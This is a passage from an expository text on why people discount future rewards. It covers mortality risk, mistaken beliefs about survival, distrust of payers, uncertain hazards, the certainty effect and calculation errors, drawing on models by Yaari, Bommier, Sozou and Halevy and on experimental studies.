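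Risks that sound large over a lifetime are often small per year. *Disability and Death Probability Tables for Insured Workers* (Maleh, Yaw and Bosley, 2026) estimates that an insured American worker who turns 20 in 2026 has a 13% chance of dying before normal retirement age. Spread evenly over 47 years, that is a hazard of 0.3% a year.

Mortality also can't explain why measured discount rates usually fall as the delay lengthens. For a 60-year-old man, the hazard of death averages 1.6% a year over the next ten years, 3.5% over the following ten and 9.8% over the ten after that. If he has no heirs to consider, he should discount the distant future at a higher rate than the near future, which is the reverse of hyperbolic discounting.

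### Impatience from the fear of a short life

In Yaari's sum, then, mortality explains very little of most people's impatience. Bommier argues that it could explain all of it.

He objects to how Yaari's model treats risks with lasting effects. Suppose one coin toss decides whether a person has a comfortable decade followed by a poor one, or the reverse. Another decides whether both decades are comfortable or both are poor. In Yaari's model, the person is indifferent between the two gambles. But many people would presumably choose the first, which guarantees them a comfortable decade. Economists call this preference *temporal risk aversion*. It should matter a great deal for death, which takes away every later year at once.

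Bommier's alternative has no ρ. The value of a life of length T is

φ(∫₀ᵀ u(c(t)) dt)

where φ is an increasing function. If φ is concave, meaning that each extra unit of lifetime utility adds less value than the one before, the person is temporally risk averse. Someone who knew exactly when they would die would give every year of life the same weight. People who don't know will be impatient, because the worst outcome is to die young after having put off life's pleasures. Enjoying things early is a partial insurance against it.

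Suppose, in a two-year example, that a person is certain to live through the first year and has a 90% chance of living through the second. They expect one unit of utility in each year they live. φ is the natural logarithm, so a small increase in utility is worth 1/x per unit to someone whose lifetime total is x.

- A little more utility this year raises the lifetime total whether or not they survive. It is worth 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × ½ = 0.55.
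- A little more utility next year helps only if they survive. It is worth 0.9 × ½ = 0.45.

They therefore give next year's utility a weight of 0.45/0.55, or 0.82. Although the person has no pure time preference, someone who used Yaari's model would divide this weight by the 0.9 chance of survival, get 0.91, and conclude that the person has a pure time preference of almost 10% a year.

The mistake would become apparent if the hazard changed. Suppose a new treatment raised the person's chance of survival to 95%. The weight on next year would rise to 0.86 in Yaari's model, with a ρ of almost 10%, and to 0.90 in Bommier's. If survival were certain, the weight in Bommier's model would be exactly 1. So if Bommier is right, it is wrong to subtract the hazard from the observed discount rate, because the remainder also comes from mortality.

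In continuous time, his formula for the discount rate at time t is

h(t) · [1 + R(t)]

R(t) = −∫ₜ^∞ s(τ) u(c(τ)) φ″(X(τ)) dτ / ∫ₜ^∞ d(τ) φ′(X(τ)) dτ

Here X(τ) is the utility the person will have accumulated by time τ, and d(τ) is the probability density of dying at τ. When φ is linear, φ″ and R are both zero, and the discount rate equals the hazard. R increases with the concavity of φ and with the amount of life the person expects to lose by dying at t.

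A 30-year-old with a hazard of 0.13% has a discount rate of 4% only if R is about 30. If the hazard at that age halved and every later hazard stayed the same, the rate would fall to about 2%, whereas Yaari's model predicts 3.94%.

Lower mortality at later ages has the opposite effect in Bommier's model. It makes a 30-year-old more impatient, because they have more to lose by dying young. The two effects can cancel. If the hazard h is the same at every age, utility is a constant u per year, and φ(x) = (1 − e^(−kx))/k, the discount rate is h + ku, the same as in Yaari's model with ρ = ku.

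Bommier proves a more general version of this result. For any one pattern of mortality in which the hazard is never zero, his model can match, as closely as one likes, the behaviour of any person in Yaari's model whose ρ isn't negative. So, at least if ρ isn't negative, data on people who all face the same mortality can never favour Yaari's model over his. Such data could count against Yaari's model, because in Bommier's model people who plan to consume more later in life discount more steeply now, and Yaari's model can't reproduce that. But if people behave as Yaari's model predicts, an economist could tell which model is right only by comparing people with different hazards or observing the same people as their hazards change.

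Real changes in mortality are large enough for the models to give very different results. Bommier supposed that 30-year-old Americans had a discount rate of 4% in 1937 and calculated how it would have changed as mortality fell. Yaari's model implies that the rate fell by 0.25 percentage points by 1960, while Bommier's implies that it fell by 1.7 or 1.9 points, depending on the shape of φ. After 1960 the hazard at age 30 declined only slightly while life expectancy kept rising, so in the 1.7-point version the discount rate rose slightly.

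The models also differ on annuities. In Bommier's model, a fair annuity offsets the h in the formula but not the additional impatience h · R, so mortality still affects how people spread spending over their lives. He considers a worker who earns $20,000 a year from age 20 to 60 and can buy fair annuities at 3% interest. When American mortality falls from its 1950 level to its 2000 level, the worker's wealth at retirement rises by 14% in Yaari's model, because there are more years of retirement to pay for. In Bommier's model, it rises by 26% or 28%.

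Bommier had no direct test of his model, but he points to differences between groups. In the United States, poorer, less educated and black people have higher death rates, and both an American household study from 1991 and Warner and Pleeter's study of departing soldiers found that these groups discount more steeply. The gaps in discount rates are several percentage points, whereas the gaps in mortality are a fraction of a point. Even between the groups with the highest and lowest mortality in the table by Arias and colleagues, the hazard for people in their forties differs by less than 0.8 points a year (0.87% for American Indians and Alaska Natives, 0.10% for Asian Americans). Unlike Yaari's model, Bommier's can produce such large gaps in discounting without ρ varying between groups.

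This evidence is suggestive but weak, because the same groups also differ in their access to credit, their expected income growth and how close they live to subsistence. There is also some evidence against the mortality explanation. *Discount rate heterogeneity among older households*, which studies English households aged 50 and over, reports results at odds with the usual finding that less educated people are less patient. If mortality caused that pattern, we would expect to see it clearly at ages when many people are dying.

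Bommier's more modest claim is harder to dispute. Almost everyone would agree that dying at 30 is much worse than dying at 80, and economists had no evidence that people are neutral about that risk in the way Yaari's model requires. A person could also have both a concave φ and a positive ρ, in which case only part of what remains after subtracting the hazard would be pure time preference.

### Survival odds and discounting near Durban

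The most direct way to test whether mortality affects discounting is to ask people how likely they are to survive and compare their answers with their discount rates. Chao, Szrek and colleagues (2009), in *Time preference and its relationship with age, health, and survival probability*, did this with 175 people in townships around Durban, South Africa, where AIDS had made death common among young adults. Age is a poor guide to mortality there, so they asked people for their chance of being alive in a year, and the average answer was 82%.

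Each person also made nine hypothetical choices between a smaller sum that day and a larger one after a delay of between a week and about five months, such as 54 rand now or 80 rand in thirty days. Average discount rates *per day* were:

| Stated chance of surviving a year | People | Average discount rate per day |
|---|---|---|
| 0–60% | 36 | 6.3% |
| 70–80% | 48 | 2.9% |
| 90% | 24 | 1.8% |
| 100% | 67 | 4.4% |

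Discount rates were high at both extremes of expected survival. This U-shape remained after Chao and colleagues controlled for age, health, education and expectations about the local economy. Age itself had no significant effect. They find it reasonable that people who expect to die soon discount heavily, but have no explanation for why people who were certain they would live did so too.

At least in Yaari's model, the hazard can't explain the high rates in the most pessimistic group either. A 60% chance of surviving a year is a hazard of 0.14% a day, and even a 10% chance would be only 0.6% a day, a tenth of that group's average rate. Something else associated with low survival odds must explain most of the group's discounting. Very sick people may need cash immediately for treatment or food, as Chao and colleagues suggest. Distrust of the later payment may also play a part, since the small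 payment was always available the same day. The researchers used imaginary money because they couldn't guarantee to deliver real payments later.

Some of the optimists may answer 100% because they would rather not think about the question, and they may give equally little thought to the choices about money. That is speculation, but the result does show that stated survival odds and discount rates don't have the simple relationship that Yaari's sum predicts.

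Boyle, Yu and colleagues (2013), in *Temporal Discounting Is Associated with an Increased Risk of Mortality*, followed 406 older people without dementia for up to five years and found that those who discounted more steeply were more likely to die. These people may have sensed that they had less time left, but failing health could also have changed their choices, whatever they believed about their survival.

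### People at risk of Huntington disease

Huntington disease comes closer to a natural experiment. A person with one affected parent has a 50% chance of inheriting the mutation that causes it, and can find out for certain by taking a genetic test. Symptoms usually begin between 30 and 50, and carriers can expect to live to about 60, compared with 80 for people without the mutation.

Oster, Shoulson and Dorsey (2012), in *Limited Life Expectancy, Human Capital and Health Investments*, compared people who took the genetic test for Huntington's disease before they had any symptoms. Those who learned before age 30 that they carried the mutation were about 30 percentage points less likely to complete college than those who learned that they didn't. People whose symptoms began between 17 and 24 were 33 points less likely to complete college than those who had none by 35. People whose symptoms began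 between 25 and 30 were as likely as anyone to start college but 14 points less likely to finish. Carriers were also less likely to quit smoking.

This is good evidence that people act on a large hazard when they know about it. But it doesn't measure their discount rates, because the disease disables people long before it kills them. A 25-year-old carrier loses about 20 years of life but 35 years of healthy life, so a degree would stop paying off well before death. Few people take the test, and those who do may respond more strongly than others would.

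Most people at risk prefer not to know. Oster, Shoulson and Dorsey (2011), in *Optimal Expectations and Limited Medical Testing*, used data on 1,001 people who had not taken the test when they joined a long-running study. Fewer than 10% took it over the next ten years, although it cost only a few hundred dollars. At each visit, a clinician looked for signs of the disease and participants estimated their chance of carrying the mutation. Among untested people whose signs made the disease at least 99% certain, the average estimate was 52%, and 11% believed they had no chance of carrying the mutation.

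Untested people's behaviour was more optimistic still. People who knew they carried the mutation were more than twice as likely to retire as people who knew they didn't, after adjusting for age and sex. Known carriers were also more likely to marry, have a pregnancy or make a major change in their finances. If untested people acted on a risk of about 50%, their behaviour should have fallen between that of the two groups, but they almost always behaved like people who knew they didn't carry the mutation. This was true of retirement even among those whose symptoms implied a risk of 90% or more.

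Some of these people may have been uninformed, since the clinicians did not tell them the examination results and early signs are easy to miss. But all of them knew they had an affected parent. Oster and colleagues argue that people choose optimistic beliefs because they enjoy looking forward to a hopeful future, and then act on them. Some delays may also have a more ordinary explanation, since a person who expects symptoms to settle the question within a few years might sensibly put off retiring until then.

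A life table for people at risk of Huntington disease would be a poor guide to the risk of death they act on. Even the risk they report would overstate it.

### Mistaken beliefs about survival

People without a serious genetic risk also misjudge their chances of survival. Heimer, Myrseth and Schoenle (2015), in *YOLO*, surveyed 400 Americans aged 28, 38, 48, 58 or 68 and asked how likely they were to survive another one, two, five or ten years. Younger respondents underestimated their chances, while older respondents overestimated theirs over long horizons. A 28-year-old man with a 99.4% chance of surviving five years believed it was 92.8%. A 68-year-old with a 71.4% chance of surviving ten years believed it was 82.4%.

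Converting these beliefs into yearly hazards makes them comparable with a discount rate. If the probability of surviving t years is S, the constant yearly hazard is −ln(S)/t.

| | Actual survival | Believed survival | Actual hazard per year | Believed hazard per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age 28, over five years | 99.4% | 92.8% | 0.1% | 1.5% |
| Age 68, over ten years | 71.4% | 82.4% | 3.4% | 1.9% |

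A 40-year difference in age multiplies the actual hazard by about 28, but the believed hazard rises by less than a third.

Heimer and colleagues think people give too much weight to vivid causes of death. Young people imagine accidents and violence, which are rare, while old people think about illness and notice that they are healthier than people their age who have already died. Respondents said they gave unnatural causes about half as much weight as medical conditions, but unnatural deaths are only about a twentieth of the total. Showing people mortality statistics before the survey did not change their answers.

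The young people's pessimism is mostly about the next year. On average, 28-year-olds gave themselves a 94.6% chance of surviving it, which is a hazard of 5.6%. Together with the figure for five years, this implies a hazard of only about 0.5% a year after that. A person who really believed this would discount the next year much more than later ones, which would look like present bias.

But these answers may exaggerate what people believe. Someone who says "95%" to mean "I will almost certainly survive" will appear to expect a 5% chance of death whether the question is about one year or five. For some age groups, people who could answer a simple question about probability made errors about half as large at short horizons, and people who felt confident in their answers were fairly accurate about the near future. The 1.5% hazard is therefore better evidence of the direction of the mistake than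 of its size.

People seem to act on such beliefs to some extent, since respondents with larger errors were more likely to save nothing. In the published version of the paper, Heimer and colleagues (2019) put the survey beliefs into a standard model of lifetime saving. In the model, the young undersave by 26% and retirees draw down their assets 27% more slowly, compared with people who know the actuarial odds. The model also fits actual consumption data much better with the mistaken beliefs than with the correct ones.

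Observed discount rates therefore reflect the hazard people believe in, or at least the one they act on, so subtracting a life table's hazard will give the wrong ρ even if Yaari's model is right. Suppose the 28-year-old and the 68-year-old both have a ρ of 3% and no other reason to discount. Given their beliefs about survival, their observed rates will be 4.5% and 4.9%. Someone who subtracts the actuarial hazards of 0.1% and 3.4% will conclude that the younger man has a ρ of 4.4% and the older man a ρ of 1.5%. The younger man will seem almost three times as impatient, but only because the two men misjudge their chances of survival differently.

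## The chance that the reward never arrives

A person may live long enough to collect a reward and still not receive it. A borrower can go bankrupt, a thief can find the savings, an official can seize the land, or the payer may never have meant to pay. These expropriation risks make up h_n, the hazard of non-payment.

Death and default have the same effect on a discounting calculation, because either one stops the person from enjoying the reward. But a lender can avoid a shaky firm's default risk by choosing a safer borrower, while the lender's own risk of dying stays the same whoever borrows. The lender's heirs can also collect the debt if the lender dies, but not if the firm has no money.

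Insecurity can make people look more patient. A market trader who expects thieves to take any cash left in the shop will want customers to pay today if they can spend the money at once. But if they would have to store it, they may prefer a reliable customer to pay next month. The risk of theft then applies to the sooner payment and lowers the trader's observed discount rate.

A payment can also arrive incomplete. *Hyperbolic discounting in the absence of credibility* (Cavatorta and Groom, 2019) models doubt as a belief that the sum will shrink with delay because of theft, graft or delivery costs. Partial and total losses have different effects when the payment is large compared with a person's other spending. Take someone with square-root utility, no other income and no pure time preference. If a payment shrinks by 4% for each year of delay, they will ask for about 4% more a year. If it has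 a 4% yearly chance of vanishing, they will ask for about 8% more, because the extra money comes only if they are paid, when each added dollar is worth less to them.

### Reliable and unreliable payers

The clearest evidence that distrust makes people less willing to wait comes from experiments that change the person promising the reward but not the reward itself. In the marshmallow task, a child can eat one marshmallow immediately or wait for an adult to bring a second. Children who wait longer tend to get higher SAT scores as teenagers, and psychologists have often credited self-control. Kidd, Palmeri and Aslin (2013) suggested in *Rational snacking* that some children eat early because they don't believe the second marshmallow will come.

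Researchers gave 28 children, aged three to five, an art project before the task. One researcher offered each child a jar of worn crayons, promised to fetch better supplies and left the room for two and a half minutes. She later did the same with a small sticker. She brought half of the children what she had promised both times. For the other half, she came back empty-handed both times and apologised for her mistake.

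When the researcher then offered the marshmallow, children who had found her reliable waited 12 minutes and 2 seconds on average, and 9 of the 14 lasted the full 15 minutes. Children who had found her unreliable waited 3 minutes and 2 seconds on average, and only one of the 14 lasted the full time. The children were assigned to the two groups at random, so a difference in pure time preference is unlikely to explain the gap.

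Disappointment might be a better explanation. Michaelson, de la Vega and colleagues (2013) point out in *Delaying gratification depends on social trust* that missing out on rewards can weaken people's self-control as well as their trust. Kidd and colleagues found no systematic difference in how much the two groups smiled and fidgeted at the start of the wait, but with so few children they could easily have missed a modest one.

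Pesch and Koenig (2018), in *Varieties of trust in preschoolers' learning and practical decisions*, ran a similar experiment with 75 children and found a smaller effect. Children whose adult had kept her promises waited 734 seconds on average, and 72% of them lasted 15 minutes. Those whose adult had broken her promises waited 535 seconds on average, and 40% lasted 15 minutes. Another group met an adult who said she was saving the best supplies for herself but then brought others for the child to use. These children did get something for waiting, yet they waited only 394 seconds for the marshmallow, so missed rewards can't be the whole explanation.

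Michaelson and colleagues avoided the problem by asking adults about imaginary payers. In their first experiment, 78 people read descriptions of a trustworthy, an untrustworthy and a neutral character, then chose between hypothetical sums from each character, such as $40 now or $65 in 70 days. People were least willing to wait for the untrustworthy character. Since everyone read all three descriptions, some may have guessed what the researchers expected. So in the second experiment, each of 138 people read about only one character, shown with a face designed to look more or less trustworthy. Those with the untrustworthy payer again discounted more steeply.

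Participants with the trustworthy payer, however, were no more patient than those with the neutral one, although they rated him as more trustworthy. If distrust caused most of the discounting in ordinary experiments, a better payer should have reduced it. In the first experiment, a trustworthy payer did make people more patient, but the effect was only about a third as large as the opposite effect of an untrustworthy payer. People seem to mostly trust an ordinary payer, at least when the money is imaginary.

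Doubts about other people can affect how long someone waits, even when the payer is reliable. *Does promising facilitate children's delay of gratification in interdependent contexts?* (2025) reports that five- and six-year-olds waited longer when a partner had promised to wait too than when the partner sounded unsure.

### A hazard that nobody knows

Sozou (1998), in *On hyperbolic discounting and uncertain hazard rates*, showed that doubt about payment can explain why measured discount rates fall as the delay lengthens, even if the hazard is constant, provided the person doesn't know what the hazard is. A known constant hazard leads to exponential discounting, in which the rate is the same at every delay.

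Someone who lends to a stranger may think that the yearly hazard of default, λ, is probably low but could be high. Suppose their beliefs about λ follow an exponential distribution with mean k, so that the density is (1/k)e^(−λ/k). If they knew λ, they would put the chance of the promise surviving to time t at e^(−λt). Since they don't, they average over the possibilities:

expected survival = ∫₀^∞ (1/k) e^(−λ/k) e^(−λt) dλ = 1/(1 + kt)

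This is exactly the hyperbolic discount function, and the lender can discount this way without any pure time preference. *A Computational Analysis of Aberrant Delay Discounting in Psychiatric Disorders* applies the same reasoning to creditors, who should charge interest in line with their estimate of a debtor's hazard.

With k = 10%, the promise has a 50% chance of surviving ten years. If the lender knew that the hazard was 10%, the chance would be only 37%. Uncertainty raises the chance because a hazard below 10% adds more to it than a hazard equally far above 10% takes away. For example, a promise with no hazard is certain to survive ten years, and one with a 20% hazard has a 14% chance, so if the two hazards are equally likely, the chance is 57%.

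Bad borrowers tend to default early, so a borrower who is still solvent after ten years is probably one of the better ones. After t years without a default, the lender's expected hazard falls to k/(1 + kt).

| Years since the promise | Survival, hazard known to be 10% | Survival, hazard unknown with mean 10% | Expected hazard if the promise is still good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 10.0% |
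| 1 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 9.1% |
| 5 | 0.61 | 0.67 | 6.7% |
| 10 | 0.37 | 0.50 | 5.0% |
| 20 | 0.14 | 0.33 | 3.3% |
| 50 | 0.01 | 0.17 | 1.7% |

*Diminishing Impatience* (Halevy, 2005) shows that this learning keeps the lender's choices consistent over time. Offered $100 now or $108 in a year, a lender with these beliefs and no pure time preference takes the $100, because the $108 is worth only $98.18 to them now. Offered $100 in ten years or $108 in eleven, they choose to wait for the $108. If the borrower is still solvent in ten years and lets them choose again, they will value the $108 at $102.86 and still wait. A person with the same discount function, but due to hyperbolic pure time preference, would change their mind and take the $100.

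The two people give the same answers on the day of the experiment, so an observer who wants to tell them apart has to question them again later or change the payer. The lender's discount rate should be low and nearly flat for a borrower with a long record of paying, and high at first for a stranger. A hyperbolic pure time preference wouldn't depend on who the payer was.

Halevy also considers the simpler doubt that some promises are worthless from the start. If a person thinks there is a 20% chance that an experimenter is a fraud, every later payment loses 20% of its value, however long the delay, which is the same as present bias with β = 0.8. Delaying both payments, as the Danish experiment did, removes this effect because a fraud would pay neither. Cavatorta and Groom point out that this precaution is almost universal in such experiments but removes only the effect of doubts that don't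 grow with the delay. A participant may trust the experimenter to pay next month but suspect that a year after that the project will have closed or lost their address.

There is some direct evidence that people's doubts follow the pattern Sozou described. *A hyperbolic decay of subjective probability of obtaining delayed rewards* reports that people's stated probability of receiving a delayed reward falls hyperbolically with the delay, and that people whose stated probabilities fall faster also discount more steeply. But impatient people might think of reasons to doubt a reward they don't want to wait for, so the correlation doesn't show whether doubt causes impatience or the reverse.

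Halevy extends the argument to death, since people don't know how frail they are and surviving is evidence that they are less frail. But ageing raises their hazard of death. With an exponential prior about frailty, a person's expected hazard falls at first only if it is larger than the yearly rate at which ageing raises it. American men's hazard grows by roughly 8% a year between 50 and 80, so a 50-year-old would need to expect about an 8% chance of dying within the year, but the actual figure is 0.5%. Learning about an unknown hazard therefore explains falling discount rates much better when the doubt is about a payer than when it is about one's own survival.

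### Overweighting certainty

Doubt about whether a reward will arrive can produce hyperbolic choices even when the hazard is known and constant, if people don't treat probabilities as expected utility theory requires. Many people prefer $30 for certain to an 80% chance of $40, but prefer a 20% chance of $40 to a 25% chance of $30. The second pair divides both probabilities by four, which under the theory shouldn't change anyone's preference. This disproportionate attraction to sure things is called the *certainty effect*, which the economist Maurice Allais brought to attention in 1953.

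The present may benefit from the same effect, since a reward in the hand is certain and a promised one never quite is. Halevy built a model on this idea in 2008. In the version that Chakraborty, Halevy and Saito (2020), in *The Relation between Behavior under Risk and over Time*, set out, a person faces a constant hazard h and replaces the survival probability with a decision weight g. In continuous time, the discount function is

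D(t) = e^(−ρt) g(e^(−ht))

If g(p) = p, this is Yaari's result again, and the person discounts exponentially at the rate ρ + h. The certainty effect means g(pq) > g(p)g(q) for probabilities below 1. Setting p = e^(−hk) and q = e^(−ht) gives D(t + k) > D(t)D(k), so adding a delay of k takes a larger fraction off the value of an immediate reward than off one already delayed by t.

The effect can be large. *Risk in Time* (Epper and Fehr-Duda, 2024) illustrates its model with weighting functions that Drazen Prelec proposed, including g(p) = exp(−(−ln p)^a) with a = 0.5. This function gives a 99% chance a weight of only 0.905. A person who faces a 1% yearly hazard and has no pure time preference will then discount the first year at 10%, but the eleventh year at only 1.5%. Someone who subtracted the 1% hazard from the first-year rate would mistake the other 9 points for pure time preference. With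 a milder distortion, a = 0.7, the first-year rate is 4%, still four times the hazard.

This means that less doubt is needed to explain the high discount rates in experiments. With a = 0.5 and a one-year delay, a default risk of less than 4%, instead of about 18%, is enough to explain the gap between laboratory rates and those in macroeconomic models.

The certainty effect makes people change their minds, whereas learning about an unknown hazard does not. Given a choice between $100 in ten years and $107 in eleven, the person with a 1% hazard and a = 0.5 will choose the $107. After ten years, only the $100 is certain, so they will take it instead.

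Gideon Keren and Peter Roelofsma tested the idea in 1995 by making the immediate reward uncertain too. When both rewards were certain, 82% of people preferred 100 guilders now to 110 guilders in four weeks, but only 37% preferred the smaller sum when both were delayed by another 26 weeks. When each reward had only a 50% chance of being paid, the figures were 39% and 33%. Adding the same risk to both options almost eliminated present bias. A model with only a hyperbolic discount function can't explain this, because it predicts that halving both probabilities will leave the choice unchanged.

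### What follows from what

Halevy's 2008 paper treated the certainty effect and diminishing impatience as equivalent. Chakraborty and colleagues (who include Halevy) show that only one direction holds in his model. The certainty effect implies diminishing impatience, meaning that

D(0)/D(1) > D(t)/D(t + 1)

for every later period t. But a person can satisfy this inequality without showing the certainty effect, because it covers only delays of one period. To infer even a weak form of the certainty effect, an observer needs the corresponding inequality for delays of every length k:

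D(0)/D(k) > D(t)/D(t + k)

An experimenter who finds present bias over one week therefore can't conclude that the participants overweight certainty. Chakraborty and colleagues prove a full equivalence in a related model with continuous time and single rewards, but both models assume that people see future rewards as risky. A person who perceives no risk and multiplies all later utility by a β below 1 satisfies the same inequalities, so an observer can't use the theorems to determine whether risk is the cause.

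In *Viewing the future through a warped lens*, Epper, Fehr-Duda and Bruhin (2011) measured how the same people respond to risk and to delay. They asked 112 students in Zurich to value 20 lotteries, and used the answers to estimate how much weight each student gave to different probabilities. The students also chose between 60 Swiss francs the next day and a larger sum, up to 79 francs, two or four months later. Epper and colleagues measured how *subproportional* each student's weights were. Weights are subproportional when two probabilities in a fixed ratio seem more alike if both are small. For example, 25% and 20% seem more alike than 100% and 80%.

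Students with more subproportional probability weights had discount rates that fell more steeply with delay. The curvature of their utility wasn't directly related to this decline, and their scores on a test of cognitive reflection didn't explain the link. Epper and colleagues think any delay makes a reward slightly uncertain, and further delays seem to add less and less risk. They suggest that weak property rights and poor contract enforcement could produce extreme short-run impatience in people whose pure time preference is low and constant. A Zurich laboratory is a poor place to test that, because nobody there had much reason to expect theft or seizure.

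In 1991, Drazen Prelec and George Loewenstein proposed another explanation for the correlation. People may respond similarly to probabilities and delays because the same general principles govern how they judge both. Someone who hardly notices the difference between a 25% chance and a 20% chance might also hardly notice the difference between ten months and eleven, without thinking of the delay as a risk.

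Epper and Fehr-Duda have more direct evidence for the role of risk. In their model, every future payment, even a supposedly guaranteed one, has some chance of failing because "something may go wrong". They estimated this chance from each person's choices and found that it was related to how uncertain that person said the future was. With one set of parameters, the model also accounts for seven experimental regularities, including hyperbolic discounting, greater tolerance of risks further in the future, and higher total discounting when people evaluate a delay in shorter pieces.

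The model accounts for so many patterns that it deserves to be taken seriously, but its success reveals little about pure time preference. Epper and Fehr-Duda assume a constant rate and note that their conclusions would hold if the rate were zero, or if pure time preference were itself hyperbolic. Because the model fits equally well under all three assumptions, we can't tell from the fit which is true.

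### The dispute over risk and time preferences

Andreoni and Sprenger also favored the certainty effect as the explanation for the results of their 2012 experiment with risky payments. But the experiment's details only partly fit the risk-based account of discounting.

Andreoni, Feldman and Sprenger (2017), in *A Stream of Prospects or a Prospect of Streams*, report that students whose payments were both risky put more tokens on the later date at low interest rates, and fewer at high rates, than they did when both payments were certain. If people give delayed payments subproportional weights, halving both probabilities should make the two dates seem more alike and shift tokens towards the later payment at every interest rate. The students instead responded less to the interest rate overall, which looks more like caution about putting everything on one date than like patience.

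Three published comments offered explanations. In two of them, Cheung, whose experiments showed that hedging matters, and Miao and Zhong proposed models that separate people's dislike of risk from their dislike of uneven income over time. Andreoni and Sprenger replied that most theories of this kind reduce to expected utility when people learn the outcome immediately, and the students in their experiment learned it before leaving the laboratory. They accepted that the proposed formulas could fit the data but doubted that the theories behind them applied to this experiment.

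In the third comment, Epper and Fehr-Duda argued that probability weighting could explain the result if people apply it to whole streams of payments. With two independent 50% chances, a student could receive both payments, only the sooner, only the later or neither, each with a probability of 25%. The interest rate determines which of the two single payments is the better outcome, so the weights can shift in different directions at low and high rates. If people instead weight each date's probabilities separately, a 50% chance gets the same weight at both dates. The weights then cancel out, and probability weighting can't explain the students' behaviour.

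Andreoni and colleagues tested this with 144 students. For example, a person might choose between $10 for certain and a 50% chance of $20, both in a week, and then face the same choice with a separate 90% chance of $19 in four weeks added to each option. Someone who evaluates each date separately will ignore the addition, but someone who evaluates whole streams, and has typical probability weights, will become more willing to gamble, because the later $19 means they probably won't end up with nothing if they lose.

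Andreoni and colleagues used students' answers to simpler lotteries to predict that 70% of the students would change their choices in a particular direction if they evaluated each stream of payments as a whole. Choices changed in about half of the cases, but equally often in each direction, and they matched the prediction about as often as they would by chance. This suggests that people look at each date separately and make many inconsistent choices. But as Andreoni and colleagues acknowledge, separate evaluation can't explain the 2012 result, so neither version of probability weighting accounts for both experiments.

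The dispute is mostly about how people combine independent risks on two dates. That problem doesn't arise when they choose between one sooner reward and one later reward, so the dispute weakens the risk-based explanation of hyperbolic discounting less than it may seem to. It also shows that a weighting function estimated from simple lotteries can fail badly when payments arrive at more than one time, as most real income does.

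### When payment is guaranteed

A guarantee is a more practical test, because if people discount out of doubt about the payer, a credible promise should make them more patient. The San Diego students had good reason to trust their cheques and showed no present bias, but they still discounted at about 30% a year.

The Zurich students had an even stronger guarantee. They received official vouchers from the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology, which they had to exchange at a cash desk whether the payment was due the next day or months later. The students still differed in how steeply their discount rates fell with delay, and these differences were still related to their probability weights.

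A voucher can't guarantee that a student will be able to collect a delayed payment. Epper and colleagues excluded four students who said they would be unable to, three of them because they would be on holiday. A student who worries about this can trust the institute completely and still consider the later payment less certain.

None of these experiments offered the same choices with and without a guarantee, so we can't tell from them what share of impatience a guarantee removes. They do limit how much of the remaining impatience doubt could explain. At a rate of 30% a year, a ten-week delay takes about 5.6% off a payment's value. With ordinary probabilities, a San Diego student with no pure time preference would discount the later cheque that much only if they believed it had a 5.6% chance of failing even if the earlier one arrived. That is implausible for a group in which 97% trusted the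 payment.

If the students overweighted certainty, the doubt needed to explain their discounting would fall to about 0.3%, using the weighting function with a = 0.5. But if they saw a payment due that day as certain, the same ten-week wait would imply a rate of only 16% when it began five weeks later. That would be strong present bias, which the students didn't show. Perhaps they were never quite certain of the cheque in the mailbox either. If they had a 3% doubt about both cheques, the rate would depend much less on when the wait began, but the later cheque would need an additional hazard of about 12% a year to produce a discount rate of 30%.

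Distrust therefore probably explains little of the 30%. It could explain much more in experiments where participants can have the sooner reward immediately but are only promised the later one, as in Kidd and colleagues' marshmallow study.

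## Calculation errors and poor foresight that look like impatience

A person can know their own tastes and the risks they face and still misjudge what a delayed reward is worth. To value it, they have to combine a sum, a delay and several reasons to discount into one figure, which is hard to do in one's head, and predict how useful the reward will be when it comes. The error term in an observed discount rate is the difference between that rate and the one the person would have if they calculated and predicted correctly, with the same tastes and beliefs about risks.

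Mistaken beliefs about hazards don't belong in this term. The 28-year-old who thinks he has a 1.5% yearly chance of dying is wrong, but his choices may follow correctly from that belief.

### Discounting with no delay

Enke, Graeber and Oprea (2025), in *Complexity and Time*, found a way to observe calculation errors where impatience can't play a part. They asked people to value sums such as $50 "shrunk" twelve times, by 4% each time, with the result paid immediately. Anyone who prefers more money to less should value this at 50 × 0.96¹², or $30.64, however impatient they are. The researchers call this an *atemporal mirror* of $50 in twelve months, because someone who discounts at 4% a month would have to do the same calculation to value the delayed payment.

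The 500 participants, recruited online, each completed 18 lists of mirror choices and 18 matching lists about delays of up to seven years, in random order. The mirror choices could earn them real money. The delayed payments were hypothetical, and participants were told to assume they would certainly arrive.

People undervalued sums that had shrunk a few times and overvalued sums that had shrunk many times. In the delay choices, the yearly loss of value implied by their answers fell by 5.6 percentage points with each additional year of delay. In the mirrors, the equivalent loss fell by 4.8 points with every twelve additional steps, so the hyperbolic pattern was 86% as strong without any delay. An unknown hazard or the certainty effect can make choices about real delays hyperbolic, but neither applies to the mirrors, where the sums were certain and immediate.

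People who gave low valuations in one task tended to give low valuations in the other. After Enke and colleagues removed the differences between questions, the correlation between people's mirror and delay valuations was 0.34. This is about as high as the correlation between people's answers to identical delay questions several months apart.

### How the error changes with the delay

Enke and Graeber (2021), in *Cognitive Uncertainty in Intertemporal Choice*, describe a simple process that would produce this pattern. People start from a rough, middling figure d and adjust it only part of the way towards the correct value:

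answer = λ × correct value + (1 − λ) × d

Suppose someone's true discount rate is 5% a year at every delay. When they judge what a delayed dollar is worth now, they put 70% weight on the correct value and 30% on a hunch that any delayed dollar is worth 60 cents.

| Delay of $100 | Correct value | Their answer | Observed rate per year | Error (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | $99.58 | $87.71 | 157% | +152 |
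| 1 year | $95.12 | $84.59 | 16.7% | +11.7 |
| 7 years | $70.47 | $67.33 | 5.7% | +0.7 |
| 20 years | $36.79 | $43.75 | 4.1% | −0.9 |

Nearly all of the one-month discount rate is error, while at twenty years the error makes the person look slightly more patient than they are. So subtracting a fixed number of percentage points, which might correct for a constant hazard, won't correct for error.

This person will also contradict themselves if they value a year in two halves. They value $100 at $86.27 across six months, so two such steps reduce it to $74, but they value it at almost $85 across the whole year. No discount function, hyperbolic or otherwise, can explain this, because its weights for the two halves must multiply to its weight for the whole. Enke, Graeber and Oprea found that splitting the interval raised the implied yearly loss of value by about 8 points in the delay choices and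 10 in the mirrors.

### Doubtful and hurried answers

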